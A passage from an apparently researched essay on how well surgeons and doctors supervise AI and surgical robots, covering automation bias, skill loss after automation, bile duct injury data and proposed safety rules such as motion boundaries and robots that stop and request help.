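Cutting the software's error rate from 30% to 1% reduces the number of errors that reach the patient from 182 to 6, a far larger reduction than review achieves at any error rate. Review also becomes less efficient as the software improves. At a 5% error rate, the surgeon refuses 11 correct suggestions for each wrong one caught, so review is worthwhile only if catching an error does more than 11 times as much good as refusing a correct suggestion does harm, on average.

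Rejecting a machine's good suggestion does harm only when the surgeon's alternative is worse. There are often several safe places to cut, and a surgeon who refuses one and chooses another loses a few seconds at most. Experts may rarely choose a worse alternative, but less experienced surgeons are often wrong about the anatomy. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* tested trainees five or six years out of medical school, who had typically done more than 60 keyhole gallbladder removals. Without AI, they correctly identified two landmarks for safe dissection, one of them the surface of the gallbladder, only 64% and 62% of the time. Those with AI identified the surface more precisely and chose safer points to begin dissecting.

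The surgeon's own error rate can be added to the calculation. At an error rate of 5%, the surgeon refuses 239 of 1,000 suggestions, 219 correct and 20 wrong. If the surgeon's own choice is then wrong in a fraction *w* of those cases:

*total errors per 1,000 = 30 + 239w*

Following the software blindly would produce 50 errors, so review reduces the total only if *w* is below about 8%. If the software were wrong 1% of the time, *w* would have to be below about 1.7%. The next table compares an expert who is wrong 2% of the time with a trainee who is wrong 36% of the time, roughly the rate in the landmark test. It assumes that both accept and refuse suggestions at the rates in the gallbladder experiment and are no more likely to be wrong after refusing one than at other times.

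| | Errors without software | Errors if the surgeon follows all advice | Errors if the surgeon reviews the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Trainee | 360 | 50 | 116 |

The expert does best by ignoring the software and the trainee by obeying it. When either of them reviews the software's output instead, the result falls between those of ignoring it and obeying it. This is one possible explanation for the finding, which Granados and colleagues cited in support of further experiments, that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

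Doctors can lose a lot by not using good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of doctors' use of AI, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

#### Why the acceptance rates may change

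The calculations assume that surgeons accept the same share of wrong suggestions whatever the error rate, which is unlikely because people adjust to the quality of the advice they receive. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 94 radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands with advice from a network that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Each participant saw just three examinations and never learned the correct answers, yet their reported trust in the AI had fallen by the end.

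When errors are rarer, surgeons will probably accept more suggestions. A surgeon who has followed an incision guide through 100 good operations has a sound reason to accept its next suggestion. With an error rate of 1%, surgeons might come to accept 97% of the correct suggestions and 90% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 suggestions, they would then refuse about 30 correct ones instead of 229, but they would catch only one of the ten wrong ones. The patient would be safer than with the 5% software, but almost entirely because the software was better, so a hospital that still described the surgeon as the safeguard would be overstating the surgeon's contribution.

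The rates could also change suddenly. After the software makes one frightening error, a surgeon may refuse its good advice for weeks, even though it is no less reliable than before.

### Doctors in other specialties

Sánchez's review includes a breast-screening study that predates the gallbladder experiment. In that 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a correct suggestion, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right grade about 80% of the time. With a wrong one, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

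Senior radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as less experienced ones, but they still gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that a senior surgeon will reliably catch a machine's mistakes.

More recent studies use subtler errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with AI, and with AI plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Without telling them, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to make them wrong but not obviously so. The radiologists tended to follow the wrong ratings. The unaided readings let the researchers separate the AI's influence from mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. However, six readers are too few to show much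 about how junior and senior radiologists differ.

Physicians can follow a machine's bad advice even without time pressure. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 experiment in which 225 physicians were given written cases about critically ill neurological patients. When the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation. Because the advice was deliberately misleading, these results are closer to a worst case than to what ordinary software errors would cause.

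In another trial in Sánchez's review, wrong advice also misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training. However, the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the problem.

Fluent explanations may make a machine's mistakes harder to catch. In an experiment by Leon and colleagues, which Leivaditis and colleagues describe, surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from approval to disapproval and only 2.59% in the other direction, so most of their initial mistakes were approving reasoning that sounded right. The models' median score for understanding the cases was 0.920 out of 1, but they scored only 0.507 for patient safety. A surgeon impressed by how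 well a model seemed to understand a case could easily overestimate the safety of its answer. STITCHES summarises a study in which better prompts made an AI's commentary on gallbladder surgery sound more like a surgeon's without making its safety checks reliable.

All these experiments gave doctors wrong advice much more often than a product on the market should. The advice was wrong 30% of the time in both mammography experiments, about 31% in the gallbladder experiment and 43% in the X-ray study. Researchers include frequent errors so that a few busy doctors will see enough of them to study. This probably makes participants more suspicious than they would be at work, in which case the experiments understate how readily doctors follow a rare mistake.

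Doctors who sometimes follow wrong advice from AI can still do better with it overall if the advice is right often enough. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, and reduced the reading work by 44%. The rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was no worse. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Mistakes are also easier to correct in breast screening than in surgery, since a woman with a suspicious mammogram has further tests before anyone treats her.

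Individual doctors also have trouble noticing that a system is poor overall. Sánchez cites a sepsis-warning model whose weakness went unnoticed in routine use until outside researchers tested it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 at separating patients with sepsis from those without. Most surgeons couldn't tell from their own cases that an update had tripled a system's error rate. Suppose a surgeon uses an incision guide in 100 operations a year, and it makes one suggestion in each. The surgeon would expect one error a year at a 1% error rate and three at a 3% rate. Even at the higher rate, about one surgeon in five would see no more than one error in the year.

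### Most surgeons have never used AI while operating

The surgeons who will supervise these systems have very little experience with them. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons and trainees from 19 countries. Forty-two (79.2%) had never used an AI tool during an operation, and the share was similar among experts, at 80%. Only one respondent used such tools often.

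Yet 75.5% said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated tool. Validation is supposed to justify that confidence, but few of them could have based it on seeing such a tool fail in the operating room. A surgeon with no experience of a system's typical mistakes doesn't know which outputs to doubt.

The sample was small, and it probably favours enthusiasts because Badaloni and colleagues began recruiting at a course in Utrecht on keyhole surgery of the stomach and oesophagus, and participants passed the survey on to colleagues. Fewer than a quarter of respondents usually operated with a robot. If even this group had hardly used AI, surgeons in general probably haven't either.

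The survey also asked surgeons what kinds of help they want. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated software that labels anatomy 4.57, software that warns of structures at risk 4.45, and decision-making guidance 3.51. They seem to want software that helps them see and leaves the decisions to them, but a label can influence a decision as strongly as a recommendation can. If software colours the main bile duct as the gallbladder's duct, a surgeon who clips it will still have made the decision, but based on false information.

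The lack of experience also limits what the gallbladder experiment can predict. Surgeons who use a guide every day may learn where it is weak and refuse its suggestions more selectively, or they may stop examining the suggestions. Nobody can tell which effect will be stronger until enough surgeons have used such tools for long enough.

### Watching a robot move

A surgeon is "in the loop" when the software suggests an incision and waits for the surgeon to accept or reject it. A surgeon who watches a robot place clips is "on the loop". The robot continues unless the surgeon interrupts, and the surgeon has to decide whether to do so while the instrument is moving.

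The closest surgical evidence comes from people watching recorded operations. In the randomised study *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of keyhole bowel operations in which the operating surgeon had injured the pancreas or a ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney. Some viewers saw the videos with an AI overlay and others without it. They recorded an adverse event when they believed an injury had occurred.

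For one of the videos, the share of viewers who recognised the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher, so the overlay may have made no difference. Less qualified surgeons did better with it. Among surgeons certified under Japan's skill-qualification system for keyhole surgery, 84.6% recognised the injury without the overlay and 70.4% with it. This difference could also be due to chance. If it is real, the overlay may have distracted experienced surgeons or disrupted their usual way of searching an image. Viewers didn't report more nonexistent injuries when they had the overlays.

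Without the overlay, about 15% of the certified surgeons missed an injury, even though their task was to look for one and they had no instruments to control or patient to worry about. A surgeon supervising a robot would have more to do and, after many uneventful operations, would be less likely to expect a mistake.

Even this study provides only indirect evidence, because the viewers were judging another surgeon's work after the fact and couldn't stop anything. No published experiment appears to have measured how many planned mistakes surgeons stop in time while supervising a robot working on tissue. The trials of SRT-H and similar robots measured how often the machine succeeded, not how well anyone supervised it.

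Three things have to go right for a supervisor to stop a mistake:

*chance of stopping it = chance of looking × chance of recognising it × chance of acting in time*

To stop a machine's mistake, a surgeon must be looking at it, recognise it and act in time. Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons are looking at 80% of mistakes, recognise 85% of those, and stop 70% of the ones they recognise. They would then stop only 48% of all mistakes, although none of the three rates looks alarming by itself. The experiments on wrong advice mostly measure recognition, because the researchers showed the doctor each suggestion and waited for a response. In surgery, complacency makes surgeons less likely to be looking, and a fast-moving instrument gives them less time to act. A surgeon's success at rejecting bad overlays therefore doesn't show how well they would stop a moving robot's mistakes.

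Surgeons could turn out to supervise a robot better than these studies suggest. An instrument heading for the wrong tube gives a visible warning before it does any damage, unlike a still image with a line on it. A robot could also move slowly near important structures or display its next step in words, as SRT-H's design allows. These features would give surgeons more time, but nobody has measured whether they would use it to check the robot or to do something else.

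To estimate within about 10 percentage points what share of mistakes surgeons stop, researchers would need roughly 100 mistakes. A realistic study would also keep mistakes rare, say one in every 100 steps, so that the surgeons had time to become complacent. It would then need 10,000 steps. If each of the 17 tasks in SRT-H's clipping and cutting phase counts as a step, that is nearly 600 supervised procedures. That many would hardly be practical with pig organs, but surgeons could do them on a simulator over months of ordinary practice sessions.

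## Whether surgeons lose skill as machines take over tasks

A surgeon who notices a robot's mistake in time still has to correct it, often by doing the step by hand, and may do it badly if they rarely practice it. Researchers have tested this kind of skill loss directly in colonoscopy, but not in surgery with autonomous robots. The evidence from robotic surgery concerns trainees who got little practice and experts who switched to a new machine.

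### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, gives the classic account of the problem. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who must also take over when the system fails. But people lose physical skills they don't use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and may be unable to tell whether the system is faulty or the last correction was wrong. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so the work requires more skill than usual from people whose skills have declined.

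Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people recall best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that supervisors at the time were relying on skills they had gained by doing the work by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

Suppose a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year, 90 of them easy and 10 hard, and makes a serious error in 1% of the easy cases and 5% of the hard ones. That is an average of 1.4 serious errors a year. A robot then takes over the easy cases and makes a serious error in 0.2% of them. The surgeon now operates only ten times a year and, with less practice, makes a serious error in 10% of the hard cases. The total falls to about 1.2 errors a year, so patients as a group are slightly safer, but those with hard cases face twice the risk. If the surgeon's error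 rate in hard cases rose above about 12%, there would be more serious errors than before the robot took over the easy cases.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for emergencies has to teach general strategies as well as fixed responses. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators almost never have to step in.

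Automation could cause experts to lose skills (deskilling) and prevent trainees from ever acquiring them (never-skilling). A surgeon may also trade one skill for another, becoming slower at clipping but quicker to notice when the robot is about to clip the wrong tube. That could be a good trade as long as someone in the operating room can still place a clip.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Detection software marks suspected polyps on the screen, but the doctor steers the camera and decides what to remove.

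*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. A random schedule then set the days when the software came on automatically and the days when it stayed off. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

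| Period | Software | Examinations | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

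But AI wasn't the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free appointments with patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points to this extra workload as a possible cause. Busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of inspection times. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas.

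The figures for AI-assisted examinations give another reason for caution. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the software helps, the rate should have risen, so either the doctors had lost more ability than the software added, or something else had lowered detection with and without AI. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when rates return to normal after an unusually good period.

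Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over an average of 27.6 years, so a change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. A doctor who has started waiting for the software to draw a box could probably drop that habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

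In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result as skill reallocation, in which doctors practise part of a task less when a tool does it reliably and spend more effort on other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish figures don't directly support it, because nobody measured whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to their critics that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials must establish whether the effect is real.

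### Later colonoscopy studies

A larger Norwegian study found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

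| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Judging by the confidence interval, the experienced doctors' rate is unlikely to have fallen from 28.3% to below about 23%. A drop as large as the Polish one would be just outside that range, although the two studies counted different things. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After it was removed, their rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start, so there was no clear sign that they had learned from it. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, which makes that result less certain.

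Both findings could be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Such a recovery would be little help to a surgeon whose robot fails during an operation, because the surgeon has to take over while still used to relying on it.

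In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study led by Taishi Okumura, compared examination rooms with and without AI at one hospital over three years. Detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. But over three years, doctors could have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors in the rooms without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. It suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, overall detection rates could stay high while doctors got worse at finding the growths that matter most.

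Opportunities to study unaided performance may become scarcer. In a survey of 124 doctors at American veterans' hospitals, about three-quarters used AI colonoscopy software in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much (AGA, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). In the same research, AI improved detection at every skill level (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*), so turning the software off to let doctors practise would mean missing some adenomas.

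### From finding polyps to operating

Looking for polyps is mainly a visual search, while surgery also requires handling tissue, judging force and putting many steps in order. The colonoscopy software changed what doctors saw, but they still did all the manual work, so these studies can't show how quickly manual skill declines. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, conclude that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery, though they consider it a plausible risk.

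The studies could also underestimate the danger, because the Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI after it arrived. A surgeon whose robot placed every clip would get no practice placing them.

Software that labels anatomy during an operation is the closest surgical equivalent to AI polyp detection. *The digital scalpel* asks whether surgeons who let AI identify the anatomy will lose the ability to do it themselves. The colonoscopy results make that a reasonable concern, but a doctor looking for polyps often doesn't know whether there are any, whereas a surgeon looking for the gallbladder's duct knows it is there and can pull on the tissue to trace it.

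### Trainees who watched the robot

Trainees can lose practice even when the robot makes no decisions. Matt Beane, then a researcher at MIT, spent two years studying how American residents learned to use the da Vinci. He watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, at five hospitals and interviewed people at 13 others, according to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

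Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the resident's help. At a da Vinci console, one surgeon can do most of the operation alone. Beane wrote in *Beyond safety* (Robohub, 2015) that residents at these hospitals generally operated for a twentieth to a tenth as long in robotic surgery as in open surgery. A resident who would have operated for two hours in an open case would get 6 to 12 minutes. A second console for the resident didn't notably increase that time.

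Senior surgeons had good reasons to keep the controls. Beane saw an expert take ten minutes to remove lymph nodes that might contain cancer, and a resident struggle with the same task for forty. When residents did operate, their teachers corrected them constantly and often took the robot back, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). One resident, quoted by Medical Xpress (2018), described losing control as being "like a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". In open surgery, a resident whom the surgeon stops still has work to do with their hands.

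Residents also learn less from watching robotic surgery. In open surgery, they stand close enough to see where the surgeon places each finger and how the tension on the tissue changes. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* explains that they can't see these movements when the surgeon operates from a console.

Beane found in *Shadow Learning* (2018) that only a minority of the trainees became competent, though all of them could legally perform robotic surgery when they finished. The successful trainees specialised in robotics early, at the expense of general training, and rehearsed heavily outside the operating room, for example on simulators and with recorded operations. They also found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. But a surgeon who specialises early and learns the robot instead of open surgery may be poorly prepared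 when a robotic operation has to be converted to an open one.

Beane's fieldwork is about a decade old and mostly concerned urology, so it may not describe training today. Its findings are consistent with a 2014 national survey of American general surgery residents, in which 63% had taken part in a robotic operation but only 18% had used the console.

Open surgery may become harder to learn as robots improve. According to *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, individual hospitals report converting fewer than 1% of robotic gallbladder removals to open surgery, compared with 2% to 3% of keyhole ones. A resident would see two or three conversions in 100 keyhole operations but might see none in as many robotic ones. Fewer conversions are good for patients, but surgeons convert mainly in difficult cases, so a new surgeon's first open gallbladder removal could also be one of the hardest. This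 resembles Bainbridge's problem, even though the surgeon still controls every movement of the robot.

### Bile duct injuries in robotic surgery

The most worrying results for experienced surgeons come from gallbladder removal. Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, used claims from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme, for about a million older patients. Between 2010 and 2019, bile duct injuries occurred in 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of keyhole (laparoscopic) ones, a difference of one injury in every 200 operations (OR Manager, *Study on cholecystectomy robotic surgery raises safety concerns*, 2023). Kalata and colleagues concluded that surgeons should reconsider using the robot when keyhole surgery is already safe and minimally invasive.

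Surgeons may have chosen the robot for harder cases. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* tested this explanation by grouping patients by risk.

| Patients' risk | Robotic | Keyhole | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.47% | 0.15% | 3.14 |
| Medium | 0.66% | 0.21% | 3.13 |
| High | 1.03% | 0.33% | 3.11 |

The robotic rate was about three times as high even in low-risk patients, so differences in recorded risks probably don't explain the gap. However, the ratios are so similar across groups that they may partly reflect a statistical model that assumed the same effect in each. The overall rates also match those of Kalata and colleagues, so this analysis probably doesn't independently confirm their findings.

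Inexperience with the robot is a stronger rival explanation. Use of the robot for this operation grew 37-fold during the period, so many surgeons must have been new to it. *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery in hepatobiliary procedures*, another review, links reports of bile duct injury to the long learning curves surgeons face as hospitals adopt the technique. *Robotic Cholecystectomy* cites series by experienced surgeons with injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1%, and a 2025 meta-analysis of more than a million operations that found no significant difference between the methods. But hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them, so the series probably understate the injury rate in ordinary practice.

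In a critique of the Medicare study, *Common Bile Duct Injury in Cholecystectomy* (Dickens, 2024) points out that claims data also have limits. A claim can show that a patient later needed a repair, but not what the surgeon saw before cutting. This gap matters because most bile duct injuries come from misreading the anatomy rather than from clumsy hands, according to the surgical podcast Behind the Knife. Steadier instruments wouldn't prevent a surgeon from misreading the anatomy.

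Feedbagel's *Study*, a news summary, reports a later analysis of nearly 380,000 Medicare patients, in which those who had robotic surgery still had more than twice the risk of an injury needing surgical repair. The robot's share of these operations rose from 9.2% in 2020 to 22.4% in 2023. The drop from three times the risk to a little over twice is consistent with surgeons learning, but the two analyses may have defined injuries differently.

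These robots were teleoperated and the surgeon decided where to cut in every case, so none of this shows that surgeons lost skill because a robot took over a task. The bile duct figures are better evidence that replacing one skill with another can be dangerous, because an expert in keyhole surgery may be a beginner at the console. An autonomous robot would pose a different risk because the surgeon might stop practising both techniques.

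### The case that machines will improve training

Machines could also give surgeons more practice. Velicki and colleagues cite randomised evidence, which predates current AI, that virtual-reality training improved performance in the operating room. AI could make simulators more useful by adjusting the difficulty, detecting repeated errors and giving immediate feedback. Simulators can also produce, on demand, rare complications that a trainee might otherwise not see during training.

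Robots make practice easier to measure because they record how the instruments move. Intuitive has an app that shows surgeons and residents which parts of an operation each performed and how. With records from many trainees, teachers could see who is getting too little console time, a problem Beane could find only by watching. Beane has since begun building an open training tool and database for robotic surgery, and believes AI could teach trainees when they struggle and advise their mentors on when to help.

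Evidence for automated assessment is still limited. Velicki and colleagues describe a 2026 feasibility study in which AI tracked surgeons' hands while they stitched and tied knots. The measurements improved predictions of each person's experience, but experience isn't the same as competence. Software can also help people perform well without teaching them, as it seems to have done for the less experienced doctors in Norway. Velicki and colleagues therefore want to know whether trainees still perform well after the guidance is removed. *The digital scalpel* finds the strongest support for the simpler practice of routinely recording operations and having experts review them with the surgeon.

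Surgeons may also be able to give up some old skills safely. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators, which most people now trust with long division. Whether surgeons can rely on a machine in the same way depends on what happens when it fails. Bainbridge distinguished processes that an operator can shut down from those that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. If a robot that guides spinal screws fails before the surgeon has drilled, the team may be able to postpone the operation, but if a robot fails halfway through sewing a bowel together, someone has to finish the join that day.

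### What a supervisor has to be able to do

A supervising surgeon doesn't need to match the robot at every task. For gallbladder removal, the skills needed differ in how quickly the surgeon must use them and whether a colleague could provide them instead.

| Skill | When the team needs it | Who else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the anatomy without labels | Before every clip or cut | A second surgeon who examines it independently |
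| Knowing when to abandon the plan | Throughout the operation | A colleague by video, if there is time |
| Moving the instruments from the console | As soon as the robot stops in the middle of a step | Another surgeon at a console |
| Opening the abdomen and pressing on a bleeding vessel | Within minutes | A trained bedside assistant |
| Finishing by open surgery | Once the patient is stable | Another surgeon in the hospital |

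Of these skills, recognising anatomy matters most if surgeons are to have the final say. A surgeon who can't tell the gallbladder's duct from the main bile duct without the software has no independent reason to overrule it, and won't know when to call for help. Manual skills matter too, but a hospital can spread them across the team. For example, it could keep a few experts on call for non-urgent conversions to open surgery instead of expecting every robotic surgeon to stay proficient in it.

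Experienced surgical teams can make up for an unreliable machine. In Beane's thesis, *Operating in the shadows*, teams sometimes had to use a poorly maintained, unreliable robot. The staff did extra work to compensate, and their patients did just as well as those whose teams used good robots. This doesn't show that surgeons who had learned only to supervise could do the same.

### A study that would measure the loss

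Injuries to patients are too rare to be the main measure of skill loss. Researchers would need about 12,000 operations in each group to detect a doubling of the bile duct injury rate from 0.2% to 0.4%. They could learn more, and sooner, by testing surgeons on a realistic simulator.

One group of surgeons would let a simulated robot clip and cut in every routine case, and another would do the same steps by teleoperation. Both groups would take the same tests at the start and after three, six and twelve months. In some tests, the robot would stop after placing two of three clips and the surgeon would have to finish. In others, the anatomical labels would disappear or point to the wrong tube. Assessors who didn't know which group a surgeon belonged to would judge recordings of the tests.

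The colonoscopy studies show that the timing of the tests matters. Surgeons should take some tests without warning while they are still using the automation, as in Poland, and others after several weeks of manual work, as in Norway. Performance would recover quickly if the problem were mainly one of attention, but more slowly if surgeons had to relearn a lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions. Such trials need fewer people, but a lasting loss from the first period would carry over into the second, so separate groups would be safer for studying skill loss.

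The study would have to be large, but still feasible. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in errors from 10% to 15% of tests, researchers would need about 700 tests in each group if every test were independent. But tests by the same surgeon tend to have similar results. If each surgeon took 20 tests and the correlation between them was 0.05, each group would need about 1,330 tests, or 67 surgeons. Adding a third group that clipped by hand in one case out of ten would test whether the occasional practice Bainbridge proposed is enough to maintain skill.

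## Rules that divide authority by task, confidence and tested skill

A surgeon with the final say may still miss a robot's mistake or lack the practice to correct it. Some engineers and doctors therefore propose more specific rules about where a robot may move, when it must stop and ask, and which tasks it may do alone. Other rules cover what the surgeon sees and how hospitals test the surgeon's skill.

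Most of these rules apply to single tasks. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* (Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante, 2026) points out that autonomy is rarely a property of a whole procedure. The *Final Report for the Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that participants thought the most realistic near-term arrangement was a robot doing narrow subtasks under a surgeon's supervision.

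### Boundaries the robot may not cross

Russell Taylor, a robotics engineer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in a 2026 commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* that models of the individual patient should keep a robot's actions within protective boundaries. Some orthopaedic robots already limit the surgeon's saw in this way. For an autonomous gallbladder robot, the surgeon could mark the main bile duct on a model of the patient, and the robot would keep its scissors a set distance from the duct, even if its network computed a movement that would bring them closer.

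Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, tested a boundary of this kind in a simulator. They trained networks to push a needle through tissue and put a separate filter between the networks and the robot's motors. The filter altered any command that would have taken the instrument outside a region people had marked beforehand, which prevented movements such as pulling the needle out sideways and tearing the wound. The filter does not depend on the networks' confidence, so it still works when they are confidently wrong. It can also stay on while the surgeon controls the robot by hand.

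A boundary protects the patient only if it is in the right place. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* makes this point about bone and brain surgery, where the anatomy hardly moves. In the abdomen, if the robot's map is off by up to 2 mm and breathing shifts the main bile duct by another 4 mm, a safe boundary needs a 6 mm margin. If a clip belongs 5 mm from the main duct, that boundary prevents the operation, and a narrower one may not protect the duct.

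A boundary also can't correct a mistaken identification. If a surgeon marks the wrong tube as the main duct, the robot will protect that tube instead. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries that attributed 97% of them mainly to a visual illusion.

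Hospitals would also need a rule about who can move the boundary, since a surgeon may find that a tumour extends past it. A sensible rule would forbid the software from ever crossing or moving the boundary but let the surgeon redraw it after announcing the change to the team.

### Robots that stop and ask

A robot can also hand control back when it is likely to fail. Pierre Dupont, a Harvard professor who develops robots for heart procedures, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?* (2025) that a learning system must detect when it is "out of its depth". He says this is still a research topic.

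In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) tested a handover rule on a research version of the da Vinci as it pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. Five networks each proposed a movement, and the robot followed their average. If the networks' disagreement followed a pattern that had preceded failure in earlier trials, the robot stopped and a person finished the task from the console.

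The robot working alone would have succeeded in 19 of the 40 trials. The networks' outputs could differ on where to move the instrument or how to rotate it, and the results depended on which difference triggered a request for help.

| Trigger | Failures caught, of 21 | Needless requests, of 19 | Tasks the robot finished correctly alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 19 | 8 | 11 |
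| Either | 20 | 9 | 10 |

With the position trigger, the robot and the person together succeeded in 38 of 40 trials (95%), up from 47.5%. The person finished 23 of those 38 tasks. However, the trials deliberately included many unfamiliar situations, so a robot doing routine work should request help less often.

A needless request can also do harm, by distracting a surgeon who is dealing with something else. Thompson and colleagues choose the trigger point by minimising:

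*missed failures + q × needless requests*

Here *q* is the chance that a needless request causes a failure somewhere else. The total is 2 + 4*q* with the position trigger alone and 1 + 9*q* with either trigger, so the more sensitive rule is better only if *q* is below 20%. A surgeon supervising one robot could probably tolerate the extra requests, but one supervising three operations at once might not.

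#### Confident errors

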